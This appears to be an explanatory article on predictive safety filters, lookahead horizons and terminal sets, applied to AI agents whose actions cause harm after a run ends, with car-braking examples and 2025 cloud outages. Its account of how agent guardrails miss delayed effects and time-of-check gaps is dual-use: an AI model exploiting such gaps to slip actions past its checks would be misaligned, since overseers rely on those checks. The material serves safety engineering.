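# Finite Lookahead and the Delayed Consequences of AI Agent Actions

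## Lookahead, safety filters and actions whose effects come later

AI agents are programs in which a model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by acting on a computer system or a machine. Some of their actions do harm only hours or days later, after the agent has finished. Developers can add a check that predicts an action's consequences before the agent takes it, but any such check predicts only so far ahead, and the harm may come later than that.

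Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. At 16:10 the agent finds a setting that controls how long a server keeps old files, assumes it applies only to log files, and lowers it from 365 days to 30. Every check passes: the configuration file is valid, the service restarts, the tests succeed, the agent has permission to make the edit, and no files are missing. The agent reports the task complete and stops. At 02:00 an existing nightly clean-up job reads the new value and permanently deletes eleven months of customer invoices, which the setting also covered.

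Each check was correct about the system as it stood that afternoon. A program that the agent never called did the damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, makes the more general point that a tool call can match the reference answer exactly without the system reaching the intended final state.

### Agents, states and constraints

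*Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats the textbook definition of an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it. A language model becomes an agent through tool calls. It writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as "run this shell command". An ordinary program executes the call and appends the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses what to do next. A run, or session, is one execution of this loop, from the first prompt to the final answer.

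*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a loop for both robots and coding agents in which a response with no tool call ends the task. "The agent finished" means only that the agent gave such a response. The server keeps running, with its settings and nightly jobs still in place. The clean-up job is a fixed script that does not revise its behaviour when its observations change, so it will delete eleven months of invoices just as it would delete one day's logs. For the same reason, it is not an agent by the definition in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

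Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, supplies the rest of the vocabulary. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define the state as a collection of variables that suffices to characterise a system and predict its behaviour over time. "System" here covers the robot and its surroundings together. An action is whatever the controller can choose at each step, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. They write the evolution of the system as

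$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $d_k$ is a disturbance that stands for whatever the model of the system fails to predict. For a drone that might be wind. For a server it might be the activity of other users.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to language-model agents, but these agents never have full access to the state. They must choose actions based on observations, such as the HTML of a web page or a text description of a scene. In the invoice case, a screen that shows the new retention value and a full folder of invoices looks the same whether or not a clean-up job is due at 02:00. Two servers with identical screens can therefore look different the next morning, so the screen alone does not meet Hsu and colleagues' definition of a state.

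A constraint is a condition that the system must always satisfy, and a safe state is one that breaks no stated constraint. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that fails if its user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living. The constraint applies to outcomes in the world, regardless of what text the agent produced. For the company above, a sensible constraint would be that every invoice from the past year still exists. At 16:11 the server satisfies this constraint, so it is in a safe state.

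Researchers define "safe set" in different ways. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) use it for the states that satisfy the constraints at a given moment. Hsu and colleagues call those states the constraint set, and use "safe set" for a region from which the system can avoid failure at all future times. They give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone is in the safe set by Kim and colleagues' definition, but not by Hsu and colleagues'.

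### Lookahead and world models

Lookahead means predicting what would follow from an action before taking it. The prediction comes from a world model, which takes the current state and a possible action and returns the next state. For a car, this can be the equations of motion, and for a software agent it is often another language model or the agent's own model with a different prompt.

*SeerGuard* (2026), a safety framework for agents that operate mobile apps, looks one step ahead. Before a proposed action runs, a world model uses the current screen to predict what the action will change in functional terms, and labels the action safe or unsafe with a reason. It doesn't generate an image of the next screen, because most of the pixels are irrelevant to safety. A program can look further ahead by feeding the predicted state and a plausible next action back into the world model, and repeating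 the process. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, call this iterative prediction and distinguish it from direct prediction, in which the model judges the risk several actions ahead without predicting the states in between.

Either way, the safety of the action depends on the quality of the forecast. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. But even a perfect world model would not have saved the invoices if it had run for only five steps. The horizon is how far ahead a prediction runs, and a lookahead with a horizon of $H$ steps yields a finite list of predicted states, $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_H$. A check can confirm that each of these states is safe, but it examines nothing from $x_{H+1}$ onwards.

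### What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between the agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and either passes it on unchanged or substitutes a safe one. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Pandya and colleagues split it into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies an alternative, and a rule for when to switch between them. The filter does not depend on how the action was chosen. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation on mobile robots, points out that the same filter can supervise a planner, a learned policy or a human operator.

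Much of the appeal of a safety filter is that the agent's builder can concentrate on the task while the filter enforces the constraints. But the filter should intervene only when necessary. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves will never collide with anything in a static environment, but may not satisfy customers. A filter that blocked every change to a setting would have kept the invoices but made the agent useless for most administrative work. Kim and colleagues therefore want the filter to leave the agent's chosen action unchanged whenever it can be certified as compatible with safe operation later on. Derajić notes that the filter's guarantee is only as good as the model, the assumptions about uncertainty and the safe set it is based on.

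Software agents already have checks in this position, though most are simpler. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it also returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. Unlike the control engineer's filter, the guardrail classifies the action from the present state without simulating future states, and it has no safe action of its own to substitute.

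The missing substitute matters because refusing to act also has consequences. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that declines to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at speed. Inaction is often safer in software, since a file that nobody touches usually stays as it is. But on the company's server after 16:10, a guardrail could have blocked every further action and the invoices would still have gone at 02:00 unless somebody changed the setting back.

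### Steps, clock time and task length

The word "horizon" has three meanings in work on agents, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions about how far ahead an agent can look.

Lookahead can mean a number of simulated steps. Zhao and colleagues test predictions up to six recorded actions ahead in digital workflows and up to three in simulated household tasks, but they warn that these counts are "not a shared physical forecast duration". The same number of actions may take far longer in one setting than in another.

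A horizon can also mean the clock time that a prediction covers. Kim and colleagues state their horizons this way, as the duration over which the filter simulates the system. A robot's controller runs at a fixed rate, so steps convert easily to time, and twenty steps of a tenth of a second make two seconds. A software agent's steps vary in length, since one tool call may return in milliseconds and the next may start a build that takes an hour, so its horizon means little unless the unit is stated. Simulating five more actions by the company's agent might have covered the time from 16:10 to 16:12, and simulating fifty might have reached 16:40, still more than nine hours before the clean-up job. If the simulator instead counted every event on the server, whoever caused it, a horizon of one event could reach the clean-up job on a quiet evening, because that job might be the next event.

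In the remaining use, a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and has nothing to do with prediction. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The first misreading listed in a METR researcher's note (2026) is that the time horizon is how long an AI can work independently. According to the note, models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people would. A ten-hour time horizon also does not imply that a model can foresee what will happen ten hours from now. Changing the retention setting would take a person who knows the system about a minute, but the consequence arrived almost ten hours later. Whether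 a lookahead reaches a delayed effect depends only on the number of simulated steps and the clock time they cover.

### Effects that arrive late

A delayed effect is a consequence that appears some time after the action that caused it. In software, three kinds account for much of the trouble:

- **Scheduled jobs.** A program runs at a set time and acts on whatever it finds, and in some systems, such as the agent runtime *Springdrift* (2026), the agent can create and modify the scheduled jobs itself.
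- **Changes that spread gradually.** A new configuration reaches one machine, then a few, then all of them, so the first machines may show little of the eventual effect.
- **Later users of data.** An agent writes a value that does no harm until another program or a person relies on it, which is common because, as *Work Agents* (2026) notes, completing a task is often one step in a broader operational process.

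These effects have different triggers, and only a scheduled job has a time that someone could look up in advance. In all three cases, the agent's run can end with every constraint satisfied before anything visibly goes wrong.

### What must be true at the end of a lookahead

Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. An action that appears to violate no constraint now can still steer a system into a state from which it can no longer avoid failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies control theory to generative AI, calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

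A safety filter that looks only a short way ahead can approve an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall that blocks the whole road 40 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes $v^2/2a = 400/16 = 25$ metres, so the driver can still stop with 15 metres to spare. A filter with a one-second horizon now checks the plan "keep going at the same speed". It predicts that the car will be 20 metres from the wall after one second and will have hit nothing. Every predicted state is safe, so the filter passes the plan. After that second, the car still needs 25 metres to stop but has only 20, so it can no longer avoid the wall.

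The prediction was accurate but ended too soon, and the action it cleared used up the last chance to brake. A two-second horizon would have caught the problem, because at a steady speed the car reaches the wall after exactly two seconds. But the same horizon would have cleared a car going twice as fast from 150 metres away, which after two seconds would have had 70 metres left and needed 100 to stop. Derajić makes the same point about robot planners, whose constraints apply only within the prediction horizon, so a path can satisfy all of them and still end at high speed just short of an obstacle. Lengthening the horizon postpones the problem but takes increasing amounts of computation.

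Hsu and colleagues start from the same limitation. A robot's mission usually lasts longer than its prediction horizon, so they require safety at every future step, but no program can check infinitely many steps one at a time. If the lookahead has shown that $x_1, \ldots, x_H$ are safe, any assurance about $x_{H+1}$ and all later states has to come from some property of $x_H$, the last state it reached.

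For machines with known dynamics, one solution is to accept only plans that end in a terminal set, a set of safe states in which a known backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. A car at rest in front of the wall is in such a set, as long as nothing else on the road moves. It is much less clear what "at rest" would mean for a server after an agent changes a setting, because the server keeps running after the agent stops.

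## Why a short lookahead is safe when it ends in a terminal set

The car from the earlier example is again travelling at 20 metres per second, but the wall is now 50 metres ahead and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second every second. The car needs $400/10 = 40$ metres to stop, so it has 10 metres to spare. If it coasts for one second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres, and the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

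Fraichard and Asama named this situation in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle no matter what path it follows. Hsu and colleagues' drone was in such a state when it was flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. LaValle notes in *The region of inevitable collision* that the set of these states grows dramatically with speed. For the car above, it extends 10 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, 40 metres at 20, and 90 metres at 30.

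### How far a collision check has to look

A lookahead that checks only for collisions cannot detect an inevitable collision state until its horizon reaches the collision. After a second of coasting, the driver can delay the crash longest by braking as hard as possible. The car then covers the remaining 30 metres in two seconds ($20 \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 2^2 = 30$) and hits the wall at 10 metres per second. The crash comes three seconds after the start, so the lookahead needs a three-second horizon to detect it. With a two-second horizon, it would find a plan that ends 12.5 metres short of the wall, so it would let the car coast.

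A one-second lookahead can do better if it also requires every plan to end with enough room to stop. Coasting for one second leaves a gap of 30 metres, but the car would need 40 to stop, so the lookahead rejects that plan at once. Under full braking, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first second and slows to 15 metres per second. It then has 32.5 metres left and needs 22.5 to stop, so the lookahead accepts that plan.

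Requiring the lookahead to end in a terminal set removes the need to reason about the whole future. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, concludes that a robot should in general reason over an infinite horizon, because a collision can lie arbitrarily far ahead. The paper allows one exception, which is that a horizon equal to the robot's stopping time is enough if nothing else moves. For this car, that would be four seconds.

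A stopped car is not safe from an object moving towards it. If the object approaches at speed $v_b$, a robot that cannot swerve has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed, which requires a distance of $(v + v_b)^2/2a$. If the wall is replaced by a truck approaching at 5 metres per second, the car needs 62.5 metres instead of 40.

Fraichard also reviewed the collision-avoidance methods behind several museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair. Each method either treated moving people as stationary or ignored collisions beyond a fixed horizon. The robots had nonetheless worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because the people got out of the way. If that is right, a robot's good safety record in places where others avoid it is weak evidence that its lookahead is sound.

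### The filter's optimisation problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, turned the idea of ending with room to stop into a general method for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a disturbance. They extended the method to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), where they call the result a predictive safety filter.

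The method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the state it has reached. Such a controller normally looks for the plan that does the task best, but the filter leaves the task to the agent and looks for the plan that changes the agent's next action least.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, state the basic problem compactly. Let $x_k$ be the current state, $u^{\text{prop}}_k$ the action the agent proposes, and $H$ the horizon in steps. The filter chooses a sequence of actions $u_{0|k}, \ldots, u_{H-1|k}$ that solves

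$$\min_{u_{0|k},\ldots,u_{H-1|k}} \; \lVert u_{0|k} - u^{\text{prop}}_k \rVert$$

subject to, for $i = 0, \ldots, H-1$,

$$x_{0|k} = x_k, \qquad x_{i+1|k} = f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}), \qquad x_{i|k} \in \mathbb{X}, \qquad u_{i|k} \in \mathbb{U}, \qquad x_{H|k} \in \mathcal{T}.$$

The subscript $i|k$ means "$i$ steps ahead, as predicted at step $k$". The plan must start from the current state and follow the dynamics $f$. Each planned state must lie in $\mathbb{X}$, the set of safe states. Each action must lie in $\mathbb{U}$, the set of actions the system can physically perform. The last state must lie in the terminal set $\mathcal{T}$.

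If the minimum is zero, some acceptable plan begins with the action the agent proposed, and the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the first action of the closest acceptable plan. It keeps the rest of the plan as a backup and solves the problem again at the next step.

The filter passes an action if there is at least one safe way to continue after it, even if the agent would never choose it. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the agent's behaviour, and the filter can check it without information about what the agent intends to do later.

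In the car example, if the driver proposes coasting and the filter uses a single one-second step, the smallest correction is to brake at about 2.35 metres per second every second. The car then ends the second 31.2 metres from the wall at just under 17.7 metres per second, with a couple of centimetres more than it needs to stop. From then on, the filter requires practically full braking until the car stops. Because the objective counts only the change to the next action, a driver who keeps proposing to coast will get a mild correction first and a severe one afterwards.

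A car can stay within the constraints and still drive badly. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a further constraint for driver-assistance systems, so that a car using the filter also settles towards a reference path.

### Invariant sets and the backup policy

The terminal set has to be invariant, which means that the system never leaves it while following a particular policy. That policy is the backup policy, written here as $\pi_b$. For every state $x$ in $\mathcal{T}$, three conditions must hold:

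- $x \in \mathbb{X}$: the state breaks no constraint.
- $\pi_b(x) \in \mathbb{U}$: the system can perform the backup action.
- $f(x, \pi_b(x)) \in \mathcal{T}$: the backup action leads to another state in the terminal set.

For the car, $\mathcal{T}$ can be the set of states in which the gap is larger than the stopping distance, and the backup policy can be to brake fully and then stay stopped. The first two conditions are immediate. The third holds because the distance to spare, which is the gap minus the stopping distance, stays constant during braking. When the car brakes fully for a time $t$ from speed $v$, the gap shrinks by the distance travelled, $vt - 2.5t^2$, and the stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, from $v^2/10$ to $(v-5t)^2/10$. In the example, the distance to spare is 10 metres at the start, $32.5 - 22.5 = 10$ metres after a second of full braking, and 10 metres when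 the car stops.

An engineer could choose a smaller terminal set, such as the car standing still short of the wall. This set is easier to verify but needs a longer horizon, because stopping from 20 metres per second takes four seconds. With a four-second horizon, the filter would force full braking even if the wall were a kilometre away, because if the car braked any less in the first second, it would still be moving when the plan ended. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name short horizons and uncertain models as the main sources of overcautious interventions.

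The terminal set can start small. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests starting with a neighbourhood of a stable steady state, or a conservative set of states for which engineers already have a safe controller. The filter can then enlarge the set, because any state from which it has found a plan is itself safe, and later plans may end there. Wabersich and Zeilinger tried this in a simulation of a mass on a spring with a ten-step horizon, and the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps. Didier and colleagues use stored plans in a similar way to make short horizons workable.

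A system with no natural "off" position can also stay safe by repeating a pattern. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, consider a vehicle that has a minimum speed and so can never stop. If its tightest turn has radius $r$ and it starts at least $2r$ plus some margin from an obstacle, it can drive in a circle forever and stay at least that margin away, whichever way it was facing at the start.

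### Why a plan still exists at the next step

If the terminal set is invariant and the model is correct, then whenever the filter approves an action, an acceptable plan will also exist at the next step. Without this guarantee, the filter would be of little use. Control engineers call the property recursive feasibility, and they prove it by constructing the next plan from the old one.

Suppose that at step $k$ the filter has found a plan with actions $u^*_0, u^*_1, \ldots, u^*_{H-1}$ and predicted states $x^*_0, x^*_1, \ldots, x^*_H$, where $x^*_H$ lies in $\mathcal{T}$. It applies $u^*_0$. Since the model is correct, the system arrives at $x^*_1$. Now drop the first action, which the system has already carried out, and append one action of the backup policy:

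$$u^*_1, \; u^*_2, \; \ldots, \; u^*_{H-1}, \; \pi_b(x^*_H).$$

This new plan again has $H$ actions, and it passes every check:

- **Starting state.** The plan begins at $x^*_1$, which is where the system now is.
- **Dynamics.** Its states are $x^*_1, \ldots, x^*_H$, followed by $f(x^*_H, \pi_b(x^*_H))$. Each follows from the one before it under the model.
- **State constraints.** The states $x^*_1, \ldots, x^*_{H-1}$ passed the check at the previous step. The state $x^*_H$ lies in $\mathcal{T}$, and every state in $\mathcal{T}$ is safe.
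- **Action constraints.** The actions $u^*_1, \ldots, u^*_{H-1}$ also passed before, and the backup action is one that the system can perform anywhere in $\mathcal{T}$.
- **Terminal condition.** The backup policy keeps the system in $\mathcal{T}$, so $f(x^*_H, \pi_b(x^*_H))$ lies in $\mathcal{T}$.

An acceptable plan therefore exists at step $k+1$, and the same construction gives one at every later step. Since the filter's problem requires the current state to be safe at each step, the system never breaks a constraint.

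The filter need not use this particular plan. At step $k+1$, it searches again for the acceptable plan closest to the agent's new proposal, and the constructed plan guarantees only that one exists. The proposal appears in the objective but not in the constraints, so it cannot affect whether the search has a solution. Even an agent that tried to cause a crash could not reach a state without an acceptable plan, as long as all its actions went through the filter.

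The argument works for any $H$, including a horizon of one step. A longer horizon lets the filter accept more actions, because more states have a route to the terminal set, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Without a terminal set, the last of the five checks can't be made, and the appended action could lead to an unsafe state.

### When the filter finds no new plan

Invariance can be hard to establish, so Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a weaker terminal set. They require only that, from any state in the set, some known policy satisfies the constraints forever, even if the system leaves the set while following it. For example, if the vehicle that drives in circles starts exactly at the required distance and turns towards the obstacle, it comes nearer than that distance for part of each lap. During that part of the lap, it is outside the terminal set defined by that distance, but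 it is still safe.

With such a set, the appended backup action can fail the terminal condition, and the filter's problem may have no solution at the next step. The stored plan is still good, so if the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the stored one into the terminal set and then switches to the backup policy. If it finds a full new plan on the way, it returns to normal operation.

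In the nonlinear version, Wabersich and Zeilinger shorten the horizon instead of replaying the stored actions. Suppose the filter takes the first step of a ten-step plan and then cannot find a new ten-step plan. It solves a nine-step problem, which must have a solution because the nine remaining actions of the old plan solve it. If the filter still finds no ten-step plan at the next step, it solves an eight-step problem, and so on down to zero, when the system is in the terminal set. This lets the filter keep taking the agent's proposals into account while it brings the system to the terminal set.

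The stored plan would also help if a solution existed but the computer failed to find it in time. The filter already has a complete fallback plan when it makes each decision, so a failed search reduces performance but not safety, provided that the model was right.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the system reaches exactly the state the model predicted. No real system does, so engineers instead assume a bound on the error and keep a margin from the limits large enough to allow for it.

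With such a bound, the filter in the car example has to plan for the weakest braking the car might have. If the brakes might slow the car by only 4.5 metres per second each second, the planned stopping distance rises from 40 to 44.4 metres. If they might manage only 4, it rises to 50 metres, which is the whole gap. The filter then has no acceptable plan from the starting position, even though the actual brakes may be adequate.

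In their linear version, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a feedback controller that continually pushes the system back towards its plan. The real state then stays within a "tube" around the predicted path, and the filter shrinks the constraints by the width of the tube. The nonlinear version tightens them gradually along the plan. After $i$ steps, the filter multiplies each limit by $1 - \epsilon_i$, where

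$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the allowance for new errors, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct old ones. A $\rho$ near 1 means slow correction.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. They used $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and a 20-step horizon, which leaves about 62% of each limit by the end of a plan. The terminal set consisted of slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, and the backup policy was to apply no force. After eight attempts, the pendulum stood upright and had broken no constraints, while the same learning policy without the filter did break them. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved. The upright position was far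 outside the terminal set, but the filter allows such positions as long as there is a way back to the set.

The formal result for this version is probabilistic. For any tightening, the system stays safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. That probability covers all future steps together, which is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability at each step. A system with an independent 1% chance of failure per step would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The theorem establishes only that a small enough error exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding its size by simulation, so in practice the guarantee also depends on how representative those simulations are.

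Larger allowances for error make the filter more cautious. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, trace part of this caution to feedback controllers that engineers fix in advance. Their filter for linear systems chooses the feedback together with the plan. It can certify more states and interferes less, but needs more computation at every step. They also give a version that does nearly all the computation beforehand but is more cautious than the full method.

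The guarantee no longer holds if an error exceeds its bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that even a minor deviation can put the system in a state from which the filter's problem has no solution. The stored plan may not help either, because it starts from a predicted state that the system never reached. They therefore let the filter break constraints temporarily and penalise the size of the violation. They prove that, with a suitable penalty and terminal condition, the system moves back towards the states where the original filter works. The proof assumes that the model is accurate during the recovery, and the violation may already have done damage by the time the system returns to safety.

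The guarantee has three other conditions. The system must start in a state from which an acceptable plan exists, because no filter can prevent a crash once a car is in an inevitable collision state. Someone must have identified a terminal set and checked it against the real dynamics. The filter must also have access to the whole state, including the truck around the corner.

The backup policy must also keep running for as long as the system needs it. A car parked on level ground meets this requirement easily, because it will stay where it is even if its computer shuts down. The circling vehicle is protected only while somebody or something keeps steering it, a difference the mathematics does not capture.

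### Learned models and unknown surroundings

Engineers can write down the equations for a car's brakes, but for many systems they can only learn a model from data. When a planning filter uses a learned model to search many possible plans for a safe one, it may choose a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an ensemble of five neural networks that all predict the next state. Where their predictions differ, there was probably too little training data. The paper's filter, UPSi, rejects any plan that passes through such a region. Elsewhere, it predicts a set of possible states at each step and requires the whole set to satisfy the constraints. The paper proves that these sets contain every state the real system could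 reach, given assumptions about the accuracy of the networks and the smoothness of the dynamics. In 100,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole, the system always stayed within the predicted sets.

They then ran a simplified version while an agent learned three simulated tasks, and compared it with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also used neural networks but had no rule against uncertain regions. The agent performed about as well with UPSi as without a filter, and it broke fewer constraints during training than with XMPSC. The largest improvements were on the cart and the drone. UPSi also failed to find a plan less often:

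| Task | Steps with no plan, UPSi | Steps with no plan, XMPSC | Time to solve one problem, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04 to 0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27 to 1.68 s |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10 to 25.8 s |

These results are encouraging about accidents during training, but they do not test the guarantee, which Frauenknecht and colleagues say their simplifications break. They left out the feedback controller and used a rougher estimate of the possible states. They also used past plans to enlarge the terminal set, so the original backup policy no longer worked everywhere inside it. When a stored plan ran out, the filter therefore passed on whatever the learning agent proposed, although the proof requires the backup policy at that point.

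The drone filter is also too slow to use outside simulation, because it takes ten seconds or more per decision and a drone has to correct its balance many times a second. In the final evaluations, the filter changed between 81% and 100% of actions, although many of those changes may have been slight.

The terminal set depends on where the obstacles are, so a robot that enters a new room needs a new one. Calculating it exactly takes too long to repeat for every new view. Derajić trains neural networks on exact solutions in advance, so that a robot can estimate its terminal set from what it currently observes. One version handles stationary surroundings, and another uses predictions of how obstacles will move.

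These learned terminal sets prevented collisions better than distance-only or hand-designed rules, both in simulations and on real robots. The advantage was clearest with short horizons and moving obstacles, as the theory predicts, because a shorter plan leaves more of the future for its terminal condition to cover.

Derajić also limits the damage from a wrong estimate. The network learns only how much to subtract from a safety measure that the robot computes directly, such as its distance to the nearest obstacle, and the amount subtracted can never be negative. The estimated safe set therefore cannot include an obstacle that the robot has detected, however wrong the network is. The set can still include an inevitable collision state in front of that obstacle if the network subtracts too little.

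## How an action in software comes to take effect late

A predictive safety filter needs access to the whole state. For a car, that mostly means positions and speeds, which sensors can measure. The state of a server also includes pending effects, meaning work that an earlier action has started but that has not yet produced anything visible, such as a job in a queue or a setting that half the machines have yet to receive. To include pending effects in a lookahead, an engineer would have to know where they come from, how long they can last and what an observer can see in the meantime.

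Much of the best public evidence comes from cloud outages, because operators publish detailed timelines afterwards. Three outages from 2025 are especially useful. Their causes were ordinary software faults, engineers' changes and conventional automation, not AI agents.

On 12 June, programs that check incoming requests to Google Cloud crashed around the world. Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crashes to faulty code added two weeks earlier. In October, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automated processes had interfered with each other. On 18 November, much of the web traffic that passes through Cloudflare's network failed. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a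 change in database permissions that had led to an oversized configuration file.

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier change | 29 May | time not published | 18 November, 11:05 UTC |
| Failures begin | 12 June, about 10:45 PDT | 19 October, 23:48 PDT | 11:20 or 11:28 UTC |
| Immediate cause removed | about 11:25 PDT | 20 October, 02:25 PDT | 14:30 UTC |
| Service normal | up to about 2 h 40 min in one large region | 14:20 PDT, later for some databases | 17:06 UTC |

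Cloudflare's start has two times because its report gives 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline.

### Scheduled and recurring jobs

The nightly job that deleted the company's invoices is the simplest case. The delay begins when someone changes a setting that a job will read, and it ends at the job's next run. In between, an observer sees a valid setting and a job whose past runs all succeeded. The delay can last up to the full interval between runs, which is 24 hours for a nightly job and 31 days for a monthly one.

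Anyone with access to the schedule can look up when a job will next run, but the harm may come from a later run. At Cloudflare, a job regenerated a configuration file every five minutes. The file listed the traits of a web request that the company's software uses to tell bots from people. The job built the file by querying a group of database servers that engineers were gradually updating, and the file came out wrong only if the query ran on an updated part of the group. For a while, each run could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

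Suppose a tenth of the servers had the update and each run used a server chosen at random. The chance of six good files in a row would be $0.9^6$, or about 53%. An agent that made such a change and then watched half an hour of successful runs would learn very little about whether the change was safe.

Work can also be paused and resumed later. On 30 September 2026, an update to network gateways in Microsoft's cloud resumed after a pause. According to Azure's status history, the update increased the number of requests to the service that manages the gateways, and the service could no longer process operations reliably. The problem moved from region to region with the update, and the last wave ended at 02:15 UTC on 1 October. During a pause, a schedule may show nothing due even though the work is ready to start as soon as somebody lifts the pause.

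Agents can add to this stock of future work themselves, for example through background processes that they leave running.

### Changes that spread

Large services keep copies of the same data on many machines, and a change reaches some copies before others. The delay lasts from the first write until the last copy has the new version. During that time, two people can look up the same setting on different machines and correctly report different values.

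Temporary copies, or caches, add a further delay. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, and they store each address for a while instead of looking it up every time. AWS restored the missing DNS records at 02:25, but customers reconnected only as their cached records expired over the next 15 minutes. Caches can also hide a harmful change, because a program with a good cached record keeps working until that record expires.

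Operators often slow the spread of a change as a safeguard. They send it to a few machines, check that those machines are healthy and then continue to the next group. This works only if the harm appears before the check.

On 29 October 2025, a bad configuration crashed servers in Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers customers' websites from more than 200 locations. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that each server loaded a new configuration, reported success and only later freed the memory that old configurations had used. The fault was in that last step, so the bad configuration passed the health checks at every stage and spread worldwide. The system saved it as the "last known good" version before the servers began to crash.

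Microsoft made two repairs to address the delay. Servers now finish all processing before they report success, so this type of problem should show up within 10 seconds at each stage. The company also lengthened the worldwide rollout from between 5 and 10 minutes to about 45. The first repair is more dependable because it removes the delay, while a longer rollout helps only if somebody has guessed correctly how long the effect takes to appear.

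The DynamoDB outage began when one copy of a change spread unusually slowly. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for distributing DynamoDB's traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put those plans into effect. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in place. The failure then took five steps:

1. One Enactor passed this check but ran into long delays while it applied its plan.
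2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the address with no servers behind it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS does not say how long the slow Enactor's delay lasted.

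The Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the action took effect. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A guardrail in front of an AI agent has the same weakness whenever a command takes effect some time after approval, because other programs can change the system in between. In the notation of the safety filter, the check evaluated the action from $x_k$, but the action took effect from a later, unchecked state.

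### Faults that wait for a trigger

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud has the necessary permission and quota. Google released the code region by region and saw no problem, because no existing policy caused the new code to run. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the program's database and reached every region within seconds. The new code then ran for the first time and crashed repeatedly because it could not handle the blank fields.

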